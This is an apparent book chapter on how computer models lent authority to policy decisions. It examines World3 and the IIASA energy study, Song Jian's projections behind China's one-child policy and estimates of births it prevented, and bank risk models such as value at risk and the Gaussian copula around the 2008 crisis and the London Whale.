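World3's developers stood by the model, making only subtle changes to it for the updated editions of *The Limits to Growth* in 1992 and 2004. Hayes reports that Graham Turner compared its projections with data for 1970 to 2000 and found a close match. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) cites studies with similar findings.

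Turner's comparison over those years supports the model's account of growth but is weak evidence of when, or whether, a collapse follows, because in the standard run the economy and population grow throughout the 20th century and decline only later. In the two-stock economy, starting with 1,000 units of ore gives 183 factories after three decades, while starting with 2,000 gives 194. An observer with imperfect statistics could hardly tell these cases apart, although the economy with more ore has much more time left before it declines.

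Other modelers tested the argument by building rival models. Argentina's Bariloche Foundation started from people's basic needs and concluded that poor countries could meet them without breaching environmental limits. That result also depended heavily on technical progress. By 1982 there were seven global models, some of them built to refute others.

*Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) reports the modest conclusions that the modelers shared at a symposium held by IIASA itself. They agreed that population and physical capital cannot grow forever on a finite planet, but that no known physical limit prevented the world from meeting everyone's basic needs. They warned against expecting "precise predictions" from models of social systems, and thought it better for modelers to state their biases than to pretend to have none.

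### The IIASA energy study

The energy study ran from 1973 to 1980 under the German physicist Wolf Häfele. More than 140 scientists from 20 countries took part. Estimates of its cost range from $6.5 million to about $10 million, at least 26 times the Volkswagen Foundation's grant for World3.

The IIASA energy study divided the world into seven regions and produced a High and a Low scenario for each, covering 1980 to 2030. It used three computer models. The first estimated how much energy people would need, the second chose the cheapest way to supply it, and the third worked out the investment and materials required. A widely published diagram showed results passing from model to model in a loop until all three were consistent.

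Häfele and his colleagues said the scenarios were not predictions, but drew what they called robust conclusions from them. The most striking was that the world would have to move to fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, large solar plants, and liquid fuel from coal. One conclusion implied opening a nuclear plant every few days for 50 years.

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to work on these models. He largely reproduced their results with a pocket calculator, as he explained in a working paper, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983).

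### Keepin's hand calculation

For electricity, the supply model solved a problem of this form:

minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = D, with each xᵢ between 0 and uᵢ

Here xᵢ is the electricity from source i, cᵢ is its cost, D is total demand, and uᵢ is the most that source can supply. Anyone can solve this by hand by using the cheapest source up to its limit, then the next cheapest, until supply meets demand. Every source except the last one used supplies either nothing or its limit, so the solution is mostly a list of limits that the analysts entered.

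The real model was larger and also tracked how supplies changed over time, but Keepin found that this made little difference. When he plotted the permitted supplies of oil, gas and coal for the region that included Western Europe and Japan, the model's final results fell almost exactly on the curves. For electricity in the High scenario, the results matched the curve until 2010 and differed slightly afterward.

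The famous loop between the models also had little effect. The link from the third model back to the first existed only in theory. Passing results between the first two changed some details, such as raising gas's share of fossil heating fuel from 60 to 70 percent, but the costs and limits that mattered most stayed fixed.

### The breeder's three-dollar advantage

Keepin then asked how far the costs could move before the nuclear result changed. The table shows the study's costs, in 1975 dollars per kilowatt of electricity supplied for a year, and the effect of raising the nuclear costs by 16 percent.

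| Source | IIASA's cost | Nuclear costs 16 percent higher |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric | $85 | $85 |
| Conventional nuclear, cheap uranium | $136 | $158 |
| Conventional nuclear, expensive uranium | $146 | $169 |
| Breeder reactor | $143 | $166 |
| Coal | $152–154 | $152–154 |

In the High scenario for Western Europe and Japan, cheap uranium ran out in 2005 and the cost of conventional nuclear power rose from $136 to $146. That made the breeder $3, or about 2 percent, cheaper, so the model added breeders as fast as its limits allowed. In Latin America's Low scenario, Keepin could remove the breeder by raising the share of uranium in the cheap category from 1.6 to 8.7 percent.

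Keepin's most dramatic test concerned the United States and Canada, where nuclear power supplied 77 percent of electricity in 2030 in the Low scenario. He raised nuclear costs by 16 percent, which made coal cheaper than every kind of reactor, and raised the limit on coal mining by what he described as 7 percent. Nuclear power's share fell to zero, while coal's rose from 8 to 85 percent.

Häfele and Rogner (1984) found a real flaw in this test in their rebuttal to Keepin, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* Keepin's 7 percent referred to all the coal that the region could mine over 50 years, but he had raised the annual limit by almost 40 percent by 2030. They reran the full model with both versions of the limit.

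| United States and Canada, 2030 | Nuclear output (gigawatts) | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Published Low scenario | 491 | 77% |
| IIASA rerun: nuclear cost up 16%, coal limit up 7% | 160 | about 25% |
| IIASA rerun: nuclear cost up 16%, coal limit up about 40% | 17 | about 3% |
| Keepin's hand calculation | 0 | 0% |

(The shares for the two reruns assume the same total demand as in the published scenario.)

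Häfele and Rogner were right that Keepin had understated the change in coal, and that some nuclear power remained. But their own first rerun cut nuclear output by two thirds, which supported Keepin's main point. Since real nuclear and coal costs had both more than doubled by 1982, an error of 16 percent in a cost projected for 2030 was plausible.

IIASA's researchers had seen the problem in 1975, when a report on an early version of the supply model found that a technology's share could range from nothing to over 70 percent as costs varied. The final study did not cite that report. It did include a test that doubled the cost of all electricity, and found that demand fell by only 8 percent. But doubling every cost does not change how the technologies rank by cost, so this test could not have revealed the problem.

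### Why IIASA presented it as a model result

Häfele and Rogner argued that Keepin had misunderstood the models' purpose, which was to keep a huge set of numbers consistent, not to forecast. They said experts had first spent years working out how much coal each region could mine, ship and unload, and that it was easy to call the answer obvious afterward. They saw the informal judgments between models as a strength. In their view, the robust conclusions came from the study as a whole, and the real disagreement was over whether the world should choose large power plants or small-scale energy and conservation.

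Much of this defense is fair. A model that only checks the arithmetic can be useful, and Keepin himself praised other parts of the program. But anyone who makes this defense can no longer claim that the computing gave the conclusions extra authority. Häfele and Rogner even showed a simpler way to get the study's total, which is to multiply 8 billion people by 3 to 4 kilowatts each, giving 24 to 32 terawatts. This one-line calculation makes it obvious that the important choice is how much energy each person should have.

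The sociologist Brian Wynne, who was also working at IIASA, became interested when colleagues dismissed Keepin as a bright novice who had discovered what every modeler knew. In *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983), Wynne compared that response with the study's publications and found that they had described the models as central to the scenarios, and the scenarios as the study's main tool for quantitative analysis.

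Wynne thought the study's leaders had set themselves the impossible task of establishing the neutral facts of the energy problem and leaving politics to politicians. He did not accuse anyone of a plot. The subject required many personal judgments, but policymakers wanted firm answers, and formal models had become a sign of credibility in systems analysis. The field also drew on so many disciplines that it had no community of close colleagues, of the kind that physicists and chemists have, who could recognize exaggeration and restrain it. The models therefore made judgments look like findings, perhaps even to the people who had made those judgments.

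This is an interpretation, and Wynne could not prove what Häfele's team privately believed. But it explains why the same models were central in the brochures and minor in the rebuttal. It also helps explain why a US congressman admired the study's elegant solution to a global problem, and why several later studies of energy and climate used it as their starting point.

### Who could check, and when

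Outsiders could examine World3 early. The Sussex group obtained the technical documentation in time to publish its critique in 1973, and the World3 team later printed the full program in a separate technical volume. Forty years after the launch, Hayes could still rebuild it to run in a web browser. This access let critics change the rate of technical progress and show everyone what happened, though it didn't make the model right. World3 had received its best publicity before any of these tests.

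Checking the energy study took longer and required better access. Dennis Meadows published a critique of its models in 1981, but without the detailed documentation, a 570-page volume that appeared in 1982. Keepin had that volume and the original computer printouts, and he worked at the same institute as the modelers. His working paper came out in October 1983, about two years after the study and its campaign of articles and speeches. He then published a fuller version in a journal as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984).

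IIASA deserves some credit for publishing Keepin's and Wynne's critiques and the rebuttal under its own name. Häfele answered his critics in writing, but no parliament or minister seems to have made him explain the nuclear result, and no government had formally adopted it. In 1992 Schrattenholzer returned to the old scenarios in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* and acknowledged that the criticism was still having an effect.

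## Population projections and China's one-child policy

In September 1980 China's leaders published an open letter in the newspapers defending a new limit of one child for most couples. Earlier that year they had seen computer projections by Song Jian, a missile scientist, who calculated that China's population would exceed four billion by 2080 if women went on having three children each. The limit lasted, with growing exceptions, until the end of 2015.

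Officials first used projections to justify the policy. They later used them to defend it, by estimating the births they said it had prevented. Both uses depended on an assumption about how many children Chinese women would have had without the policy.

### A missile scientist turns to population

Song worked on missile guidance and had trained in Moscow in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a target. Few demographers were left to compete with him. In UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh explains that sociology and demography were "essentially demolished under Mao", while most defense scientists could keep working. Song also had the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser.

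By Greenhalgh's account, Song went to a congress on automatic control in Helsinki in 1978 and came across the Club of Rome's ideas about population. He and his colleagues then treated China's population as something to steer by changing the number of births per woman. Their target was an "ideal" population of 650 to 700 million in a hundred years, about two thirds of its size at the time. Their best path cut fertility to one child per couple by 1985, held it there for 20 to 40 years, and then raised it slowly to 2.1 births per woman, the level at which a population replaces itself.

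Song presented his method at a conference in Chengdu in 1979. Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer who opposed the one-child limit, met him there. Liang told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a century of population figures within an hour, at a time when hardly anyone had a computer. He noticed that the demonstration fascinated even the head of the State Council's family planning office, and guessed that the leaders would accept Song's methods.

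In early 1980 two vice premiers, Chen Muhua and Wang Zhen, recommended Song's work to Chen Yun, the second most powerful man in the leadership. Song's highest scenario assumed three births per woman and put the population at more than 3 billion by 2050 and 4.26 billion by 2080. In April he argued for a near-universal one-child limit at a secret high-level meeting.

### A century of population by hand

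A population projection starts with the number of people of each age and sex. For each year, a computer program removes those expected to die, makes the survivors a year older, and multiplies the number of women of each age by a birth rate to get the newborns. It repeats the calculation for as many years as the user wants.

Three age groups and steps of 25 years are enough to do this by hand. At each step, the people under 25 move into the middle group, 70 percent of the middle group survive into the oldest group, and the oldest group dies. The new youngest group is:

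children = people previously under 25 × (births per woman ÷ 2.1)

At three births per woman, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the last. This is three divided by 2.1 rather than 2, because some people die young and slightly more boys than girls are born.

In 1980 China had roughly 520 million people under 25, 310 million aged 25 to 49, and 150 million aged 50 or older. At three births per woman, those age groups would have numbered 728 million, 520 million and 217 million by 2005, or 1.47 billion altogether. The table continues this calculation and compares it with other birth rates, in billions of people.

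| Year | Three births throughout | Three births until 2005, then 2.1 | 2.1 births throughout | One birth until 2005, then 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2005 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.26 | 0.99 |
| 2030 | 2.11 | 1.82 | 1.40 | 0.86 |
| 2055 | 2.96 | 1.97 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| 2080 | 4.14 | 1.97 | 1.40 | 0.67 |

The first scenario comes within 3 percent of Song's total for 2080, and the last ends within his ideal range. Even at 2.1 births per woman, the population grows by more than 40 percent, because China had so many young people who had not yet had children. Demographers call this population momentum, and it gave the leaders good reason to expect growth.

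China's population would reach four billion by 2080 only if fertility stayed at three births per woman for four generations in a row, with each generation about 1.4 times as large as the last (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 3.8). If fertility fell to 2.1 after the first generation, the 2080 total would be less than half as large, even with population momentum.

Chinese fertility was already falling fast, from 5.7 births per woman in 1969 to 2.7 in 1978, according to Chen and Huang's *The power of the government*. They link the decline to the family planning agencies that provinces set up from 1969. So in Song's highest scenario, fertility stayed for a century at a level that China had probably already fallen below.

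The figure of three births per woman came from a 1975 survey, and better data later showed that fertility that year had been about 3.6. In *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) found a footnote from 1985 in which Song and a coauthor wrote that the difference had no effect on the projection. But in the hand calculation, using 3.6 births instead of three raises the 2080 total from about 4 billion to about 8 billion. The footnote makes sense only if three births was one of several assumed rates, not an estimate of what would happen without a new policy. In that case, the 4.26 billion was not a forecast, and the leaders had no reason to be frightened by it.

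### Whether the mathematics persuaded the leaders

Greenhalgh has made the fullest case that Song's work changed the policy. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that he used his resources and self-confidence as an elite defense scientist to redefine the population problem, and that he convinced leaders his solution was "the only way out". The publisher of her later book, *Just One Child*, says aerospace engineers "hijacked" population policymaking.

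Her argument is partly about Liang, who lost the debate. He wanted a limit of two children, with late marriage and long gaps between births. He warned that a one-child rule was unrealistic for farmers, would leave too few workers, and would create families in which one child had two parents and four grandparents to support. According to another article from Marketplace (2010), which draws on Greenhalgh's book, the leaders discussed the risk of having too few workers, soldiers and people to care for the old, but put economic growth first.

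The dates are a problem for the strongest version of her thesis. In October 1978 the party's central leadership approved a report recommending that couples have one child at best and two at most. The report came from a group led by Chen Muhua, who proposed the one-child policy itself in 1979 with support from Chen Yun and Deng Xiaoping. Song's figures reached the top leaders only in early 1980, so they cannot have been the source of the idea. They could still have affected how strict the policy became. Free Malaysia Today's *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026) reports that the leaders decided to carry out Chen Muhua's proposal only after hearing the figure of 4.26 billion.

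The leaders also had their own economic reason to limit births, which did not require a hundred-year projection. Deng's government wanted output to reach $1,000 per person by 2000. According to White (2019), in *Policy Case Study*, leading scientists announced in 1979 that meeting this target meant keeping the population within 1.2 billion, and therefore limiting couples to one child. The open letter warned that the population would reach 1.5 billion by 2000 if the government did nothing. With the same total output, each person would then have had a fifth less than in a population of 1.2 billion.

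Even this target did not clearly require one child per couple. In 1985 John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that Liang's two-child plan could also have kept the population under 1.2 billion in 2000 (recounted in Goodkind 2017, *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*). There is no sign that the leaders asked for such a comparison before choosing the one-child policy.

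Most later scholars give Song a smaller part than Greenhalgh does. Wang and Cai, writing with Baochang Gu in 2013, concluded that the idea came from party leaders and that scientists supplied evidence to support it. Goodkind, who disagrees with them about almost everything else, has compared Song's group to expert witnesses for a government that had already made up its mind. Liang remembers the demonstration in Chengdu himself, but he too thinks Greenhalgh overemphasizes Song. In *解釋中國人口政策的歷史分期*, a Chinese study of how the policy changed over time, Liu, Xiong and De start from the paradox that the state did not strictly plan births when it planned the whole economy, but did so once it began to build markets. They explain this by changes in the leaders' political and economic ideas, and reject the view that population policy was ever a purely scientific question.

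Another criticism concerns the link to the Club of Rome. *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), a post on The Seneca Effect blog that is sympathetic to the Club, points out that Song only extrapolated population trends, which can be done with pencil and paper, and did not build a world model like the one behind *The Limits to Growth*. The post also reports that the proceedings of the Helsinki congress list 294 papers, none devoted to population growth, and do not mention Song, although he may have attended without speaking. The hand calculation shows that the post is right about the mathematics, but this does little to weaken Greenhalgh's claim about persuasion, because a simple calculation can impress people who have never seen a computer do it.

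Song's projections may well have helped the policy's supporters defeat the two-child alternative and overcome other leaders' doubts that a near-universal limit was feasible, but they probably did not create the policy. Historians cannot be much more definite, because the government has never published minutes of the key meetings.

### Four hundred million births

The near-universal limit lasted only about five years. From the mid-1980s, most rural couples whose first child was a girl could have a second. By the early 2000s, the census showed fertility well below replacement. In 2004, a group that included almost all of China's leading demographers sent the government a proposal based on three years of research into the policy's effects and how to phase it out.

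The family planning commission, whose existence depended on birth control, responded in May 2006, when its minister, Zhang Weiqing, announced that China's birth control programs had prevented 400 million births since 1970, not counting any that economic development had prevented. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, a vice minister presented the same figure as a contribution to fighting climate change. By then, Wang and colleagues note, the starting date had moved from 1970 to 1980, which gave the one-child policy credit for births prevented in the 1970s as well.

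The number grew out of a study that the commission sponsored in the 1990s. According to *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (Hvistendahl, 2017), the researchers extended the slow decline in the birth rate between 1950 and 1970 as a straight line, which gave 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998. The actual rate was 15.6. They counted the difference in each year as births prevented, for a total of 338 million. A straight line fits those two decades poorly, because famine and recovery took the rate from 18.2 in 1961 to 43.4 in 1963.

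Wang, Cai and Gu compared China with 16 developing countries that had similar birth rates in 1970. By 1998 the average rate in those countries had fallen to about 22 births per 1,000 people, which halves the supposed effect of China's programs in that year. Wang, Cai and Gu chose not to calculate a new total of births prevented because they thought any such number would be unreliable and easy to misuse.

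Daniel Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau who published the work independently, did calculate one. He projected China's population from 1970 as if its fertility had followed that of Vietnam, India, or the same 16 countries, then subtracted China's actual or likely population.

| Fertility path | Extra people by 2005 (millions) | By 2015 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 257 | 362 | 705 |
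| 16 countries | 381 | 520 | 945 |
| India | 639 | 940 | 2,095 |

Goodkind considered Vietnam the best single comparison and India a high upper bound, because Indians had less education than Chinese people. He therefore settled on an estimate of 360 to 520 million fewer people in China by 2015. The totals keep growing after the policy ends because they include the descendants that those people would have had. Using the 16 countries, he attributed about 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child years and the rest to the program of the 1970s.

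Wang and colleagues obtained Goodkind's data and reran the projection. They could reproduce the 400 million only by assuming that, without the one-child policy, fertility would have jumped from 2.8 births per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980. Goodkind told Hvistendahl that he had assumed a jump to 4.0, because the government had lowered the marriage age and couples were making up for births they had postponed. Either jump is far larger than the one at the start of the American baby boom, when fertility rose by less than half a birth in a year. Goodkind's article had described a rebound to slightly above three births, and when Wang and colleagues assumed that instead, the estimate for 2015 fell to between 130 and 239 million. They also objected that he had compared the one-child policy with having no birth control program, when the realistic alternative was to continue the program of the 1970s.

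Goodkind's other main argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that very low fertility came to China two or three decades early. China's fertility reached 1.5 births per woman when income per person was only $2,880, less than a third of Thailand's income when Thai fertility reached the same level. Wang and colleagues replied that the countries in his comparison reached 1.5 at incomes anywhere from $3,000 to $38,000, so there is no normal income for reaching that level, and that Thailand's fertility fell along much the same path as China's without coercion. Goodkind may be right that birth planning since 1970 had a very large effect, but the evidence that the one-child policy alone prevented 400 million births is weak.

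Estimates of how large China's population would have grown without birth limits still differ widely. A campaigner against the policy, writing in Taipei Times (2023), puts the peak at about 1.6 billion, while Goodkind's 16-country projection exceeds 2.1 billion. Nobody can check either figure against observation, so an agency that needs a large number can get one by choosing a comparison that produces it.

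### Who could object and who answered

In 1980 China had no independent body that could rerun Song's projection assuming falling fertility, and no elected opposition that could demand that one do so. The legislature approved the policy in September. Liang objected inside the system, but he had to persuade the same people who had proposed the limit.

In 1984 Liang persuaded the leadership to let Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, try a two-child limit with late marriage and long gaps between births. Riley (2017), in *The Experiment of Eight Million People*, found that pilots of this kind ran in several rural counties for more than thirty years and had good demographic and social results. Liang says that Yicheng's birth rate in the 2000 census was below the national average. Goodkind cites research that found the county's birth rate had been low since the 1940s and its officials were also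 highly coercive, though Wang and colleagues distrust the historical figures because they show no trace of the famine. Yicheng's results were a reason to run larger trials, although they do not prove that a two-child rule would have worked everywhere. The government did not adopt a two-child limit nationally until 2015.

Local officials had to answer for missing their birth targets, just as the people at the bottom had to explain bad hamlet grades in Vietnam. White writes that a poor result could end a career, and that the pressure led to forced abortions and, in 1983, a fourfold increase in sterilizations of women. The pressure also led officials to hide births from their superiors, which damaged the data for the next projections.

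The senior people behind the policy did well. Song ran the State Science and Technology Commission from 1985 to 1998 and then became president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Peng Peiyun, who oversaw the policy's enforcement for years, was never held to account. She died in December 2025 at 96, and some obituaries called her "reform-minded". Greenhalgh believes Chinese leaders came to see the policy as a "terrible mistake" within a few years but could not admit it publicly.

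## Bank risk models before and after the 2008 crisis

From 1998, many of the world's largest banks used their own computer models to work out how much capital their trading required. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. A model that produced a lower risk figure let a bank trade more with the same capital, so banks had a reason to prefer such models. Officials in Vietnam and China had quoted models to support a policy, but bank regulators gave the results of the banks' models legal force.

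When banks suffered huge losses in 2007 and 2008, some executives said their models had made such losses look almost impossible. Regulators responded with rules on who checks a model, how far it may reduce the capital a bank must hold and, in Britain, which manager is responsible for it.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. JPMorgan popularized the measure in 1994 by publishing its method. In the simplest version, the modeler assumes that daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, and estimates their standard deviation (roughly, the size of a typical daily move) from past data. On a bell curve, 1 percent of days fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so:

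one-day 99% VaR = portfolio value × daily standard deviation × 2.33

For a $100 million portfolio with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, this gives $2.33 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year.

VaR does not measure how large losses will be when they exceed the VaR threshold. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a rare event, earning $20,000 on most days but with a 0.5 percent chance each day of losing $50 million. The chance of a loss is below 1 percent, so the 99 percent VaR is zero, even though the trade loses about $230,000 a day on average.

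The result also depends on which past days the modeler includes. The table shows the formula's results for the same $100 million portfolio over three windows of 250 trading days. On calm days the standard deviation is 0.5 percent, and on turbulent days it is 2 percent.

| Days in the window | Overall standard deviation | One-day 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 200 calm, 50 turbulent | 1% | $2.33 million |
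| 250 calm | 0.5% | $1.16 million |
| 250 turbulent | 2% | $4.65 million |

Once the 50 turbulent days are more than a year old, they drop out of the window and VaR halves, even though the bank still holds the same assets. If turbulence then returns, the bank will lose more than its VaR on about 28 percent of days instead of 1 percent.

### Capital from the bank's own model

In January 1996 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on standards for national regulators to adopt, let banks use VaR to set their capital. Each day a bank estimated its 99 percent VaR over ten days. Its capital requirement was at least three times the average estimate from the previous 60 trading days, or the latest estimate if that was higher. Many banks got the ten-day figure by multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of ten. For the example portfolio, this gives a ten-day VaR of $7.4 million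 and a capital requirement of about $22 million.

The multiplier was a crude allowance for everything the model might miss, and it rose when the model performed badly. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) required banks to backtest their models by comparing past estimates with what then happened. National regulators copied the procedure closely. *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, for example, requires a bank to count the days among the last 250 on which its loss exceeded its one-day VaR. These days are called exceptions, and their number puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone.

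| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance with an accurate model | Chance if exceptions are twice as common as they should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.02% | 3% |

The last two columns show why the Basel Committee did not choose a single pass mark. A good model will sometimes have five bad days by chance, and a poor one will often have fewer. *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, in the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), gives this as the reason for a middle zone, where the results could come from either kind of model.

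Backtesting was a real safeguard, and the models in Vietnam, at IIASA and in Beijing faced no comparable test. But the penalty for failing was small. For the example portfolio, a bank that halved its VaR by using data from a calm period, then failed its backtest so badly that its multiplier rose to four, would need $14.7 million of capital. A bank with the higher VaR and a perfect record would need $22 million. The test also counted losses of $3 million and $50 million as one exception each.

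### The Gaussian copula and the AAA rating

Banks used value at risk (VaR) to estimate trading losses over a period of days. To value and rate mortgage-backed securities, banks and rating agencies also had to estimate how many borrowers would default together over several years.

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds whose owners take losses in a fixed order. Suppose the junior investors absorb all losses up to 20 percent of the pool, and the senior investors absorb the rest. The senior investors' risk depends less on the average number of defaults than on whether the defaults happen all at once.

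In 2000 David X. Li, a mathematician working in finance, published a convenient way to calculate this, the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form each loan i gets a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M represents the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and Zᵢ represents borrower i's own luck. Both follow a bell curve. The loan defaults if its score falls below a cutoff, which the modeler sets so that each loan has the right overall chance of default, p. The parameter ρ is the correlation. At zero, borrowers default independently, and at one, they all default together or not at all. In a very large pool, the chance that more than a share K of the loans default is:

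Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(K)) ÷ √ρ]

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point for a given share. The table assumes that each loan has a 5 percent chance of default, that lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans, and that senior investors lose money once more than 20 percent of the loans default.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that senior investors lose money |
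|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% (1 in 9,000) |
| 0.10 | 0.4% (1 in 270) |
| 0.20 | 2.3% (1 in 43) |
| 0.30 | 4.3% (1 in 23) |

Average defaults are 5 percent in every row. The top row would easily justify AAA, the highest rating, and the bottom two would fall far short of it. The result depended largely on one number that few readers saw, as it did with the elasticity in DRI's oil model.

Rating agencies had little evidence for choosing that number. Subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit, had a short history, and American house prices had not fallen substantially nationwide since the 1930s. The problem was worst in CDOs built from the lower-rated slices of other mortgage securities. Each slice covered a narrow band of losses, so a national fall in prices large enough to wipe out one would wipe out most of the others too.

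The agencies underestimated the chance of default as well as the correlation between defaults. In the example, doubling the chance of default to 10 percent while keeping ρ at 0.05 raises the senior investors' risk from 0.01 percent to 2 percent. The agencies used the copula mainly for CDOs and rated ordinary mortgage securities with other models.

AAA ratings changed what investors bought, because many pension funds could buy only highly rated securities and American rules let banks hold less capital against them. A bank typically needed $4 of capital for every $100 of mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities. Buyers could also cite the ratings to defend their decisions if the securities lost money.

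People who used the Gaussian copula often knew its faults. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed specialists who ran the model in banks and found that many disliked it but kept using it because everyone else did and their accountants accepted it for booking profits.

### What the inquiries found

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in January 2011 that banks and rating agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgment. "Too often, risk management became risk justification," it concluded. It found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Only six of the ten commissioners signed the report. They also blamed reckless lending, heavy borrowing and weak regulation, so the report does not support the popular idea that a formula caused the crisis.

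Britain's Financial Services Authority reached a similar view of the models in the Turner Review of March 2009, which criticized a "misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths". The review pointed out that models based on a short period of recent data make trading look safe after a calm period, which encourages banks to trade more as danger builds.

In 2008, at the request of the Swiss banking regulator, UBS reported on how it had lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages the year before. Much of the loss came from the slices of CDOs that looked safest. UBS had bought protection against the first few percent of losses on some of these slices, and its risk systems treated those positions as fully hedged. Like the insurance trade above, the positions added nothing to VaR, so they didn't count against the traders' risk limits.

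The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on CDOs, and its model estimated how likely it was to have to pay. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit that sold these contracts, told investors that he could not imagine a reasonable scenario of "losing $1 in any of those transactions". But the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash as soon as the CDOs' market prices or its own credit rating fell, and the model did not estimate those demands. These demands helped push AIG into a government rescue in September 2008.

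### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 a Goldman Sachs hedge fund that traded by computer model lost about 30 percent of its value in a week. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the Financial Times that Goldman was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

On a bell curve, a loss of that size should happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. Even someone who had put the odds at a billion to one that the model was right should have concluded after one such day that it was wrong. Viniar was describing a fault in Goldman's estimate of risk, but his phrase made it sound like very bad luck.

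Charles Prince, the former chief executive of Citigroup, made a similar argument to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about some $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities that had helped bring his bank down. He said it would not have been useful for someone to warn him of "a one in a billion chance" that they would go bad. Both men moved the discussion from people's choice of how much to own to the odds given by a model or a rating, though neither literally blamed a computer.

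In 2015 the rating agency Standard & Poor's settled with the Justice Department and several states for $1.375 billion. It acknowledged that concern for its relationships with the banks issuing CDOs had affected when it tested and introduced updates to its rating model. Moody's, another rating agency, settled for $864 million in 2017.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan came through the crisis in better shape than most of its rivals. But in 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the largest positions the London Whale. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the affair in a 300-page report, printed with the testimony in *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1*.

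In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank's own limit. The usual remedy is to sell something, but the office hurried through a new VaR model it had been developing, arguing that the old one overstated the risk. When the new model came into use at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. Meanwhile, the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March.

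Part of the drop came from a spreadsheet error. According to JPMorgan's internal investigation, staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved the measured volatility. For example, if a rate rises from 10 to 12, the change is 18 percent of the average (2 ÷ 11) but only 9 percent of the sum (2 ÷ 22).

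In February another of the bank's models, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a full year, which turned out to be roughly right. Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk officer, wrote that such results looked like "garbage". The office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year, and managers usually raised the limit or questioned the measure.

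In April JPMorgan also publicly reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. On May 10 it returned to the old model, corrected the figure to $129 million and disclosed $2 billion of losses. The lower figure had let the traders keep buying, so this is an unusually clear case of a model's output changing a decision. People had also clearly chosen the new model for its output.

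More people had to explain themselves than in any of the earlier cases. Ina Drew, who had run the office, and Weiland testified to the Senate. So did three officials of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and had missed the warning signs. Drew lost her job and gave back about two years' pay, and the board halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012. JPMorgan paid regulators just over $1 billion.

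### Effective challenge

American regulators already had a safeguard against this kind of model change. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the knowledge, independence and power to get a model changed.

JPMorgan had such reviewers in its Model Review Group, which approved the new VaR model nine months after the guidance came out. The bank's investigators found some evidence that the group had sped up its work under pressure from the investment office and may have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result. The reviewers had knowledge and a separate reporting line, but they seem to have lacked the power to make a profitable business wait.

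Something similar happened ten years later at Silicon Valley Bank. Its model indicated that rising interest rates would do more damage than the bank's own limits allowed. The Federal Reserve's later review found that managers had lowered the measured risk by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, when they should have dealt with the risk itself. The bank failed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

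These two failures suggest that effective challenge is weakest when a bank has already broken a limit and a different model would bring it back within the limit. They don't show that effective challenge is useless, because nobody hears about the bad models that reviewers stop.

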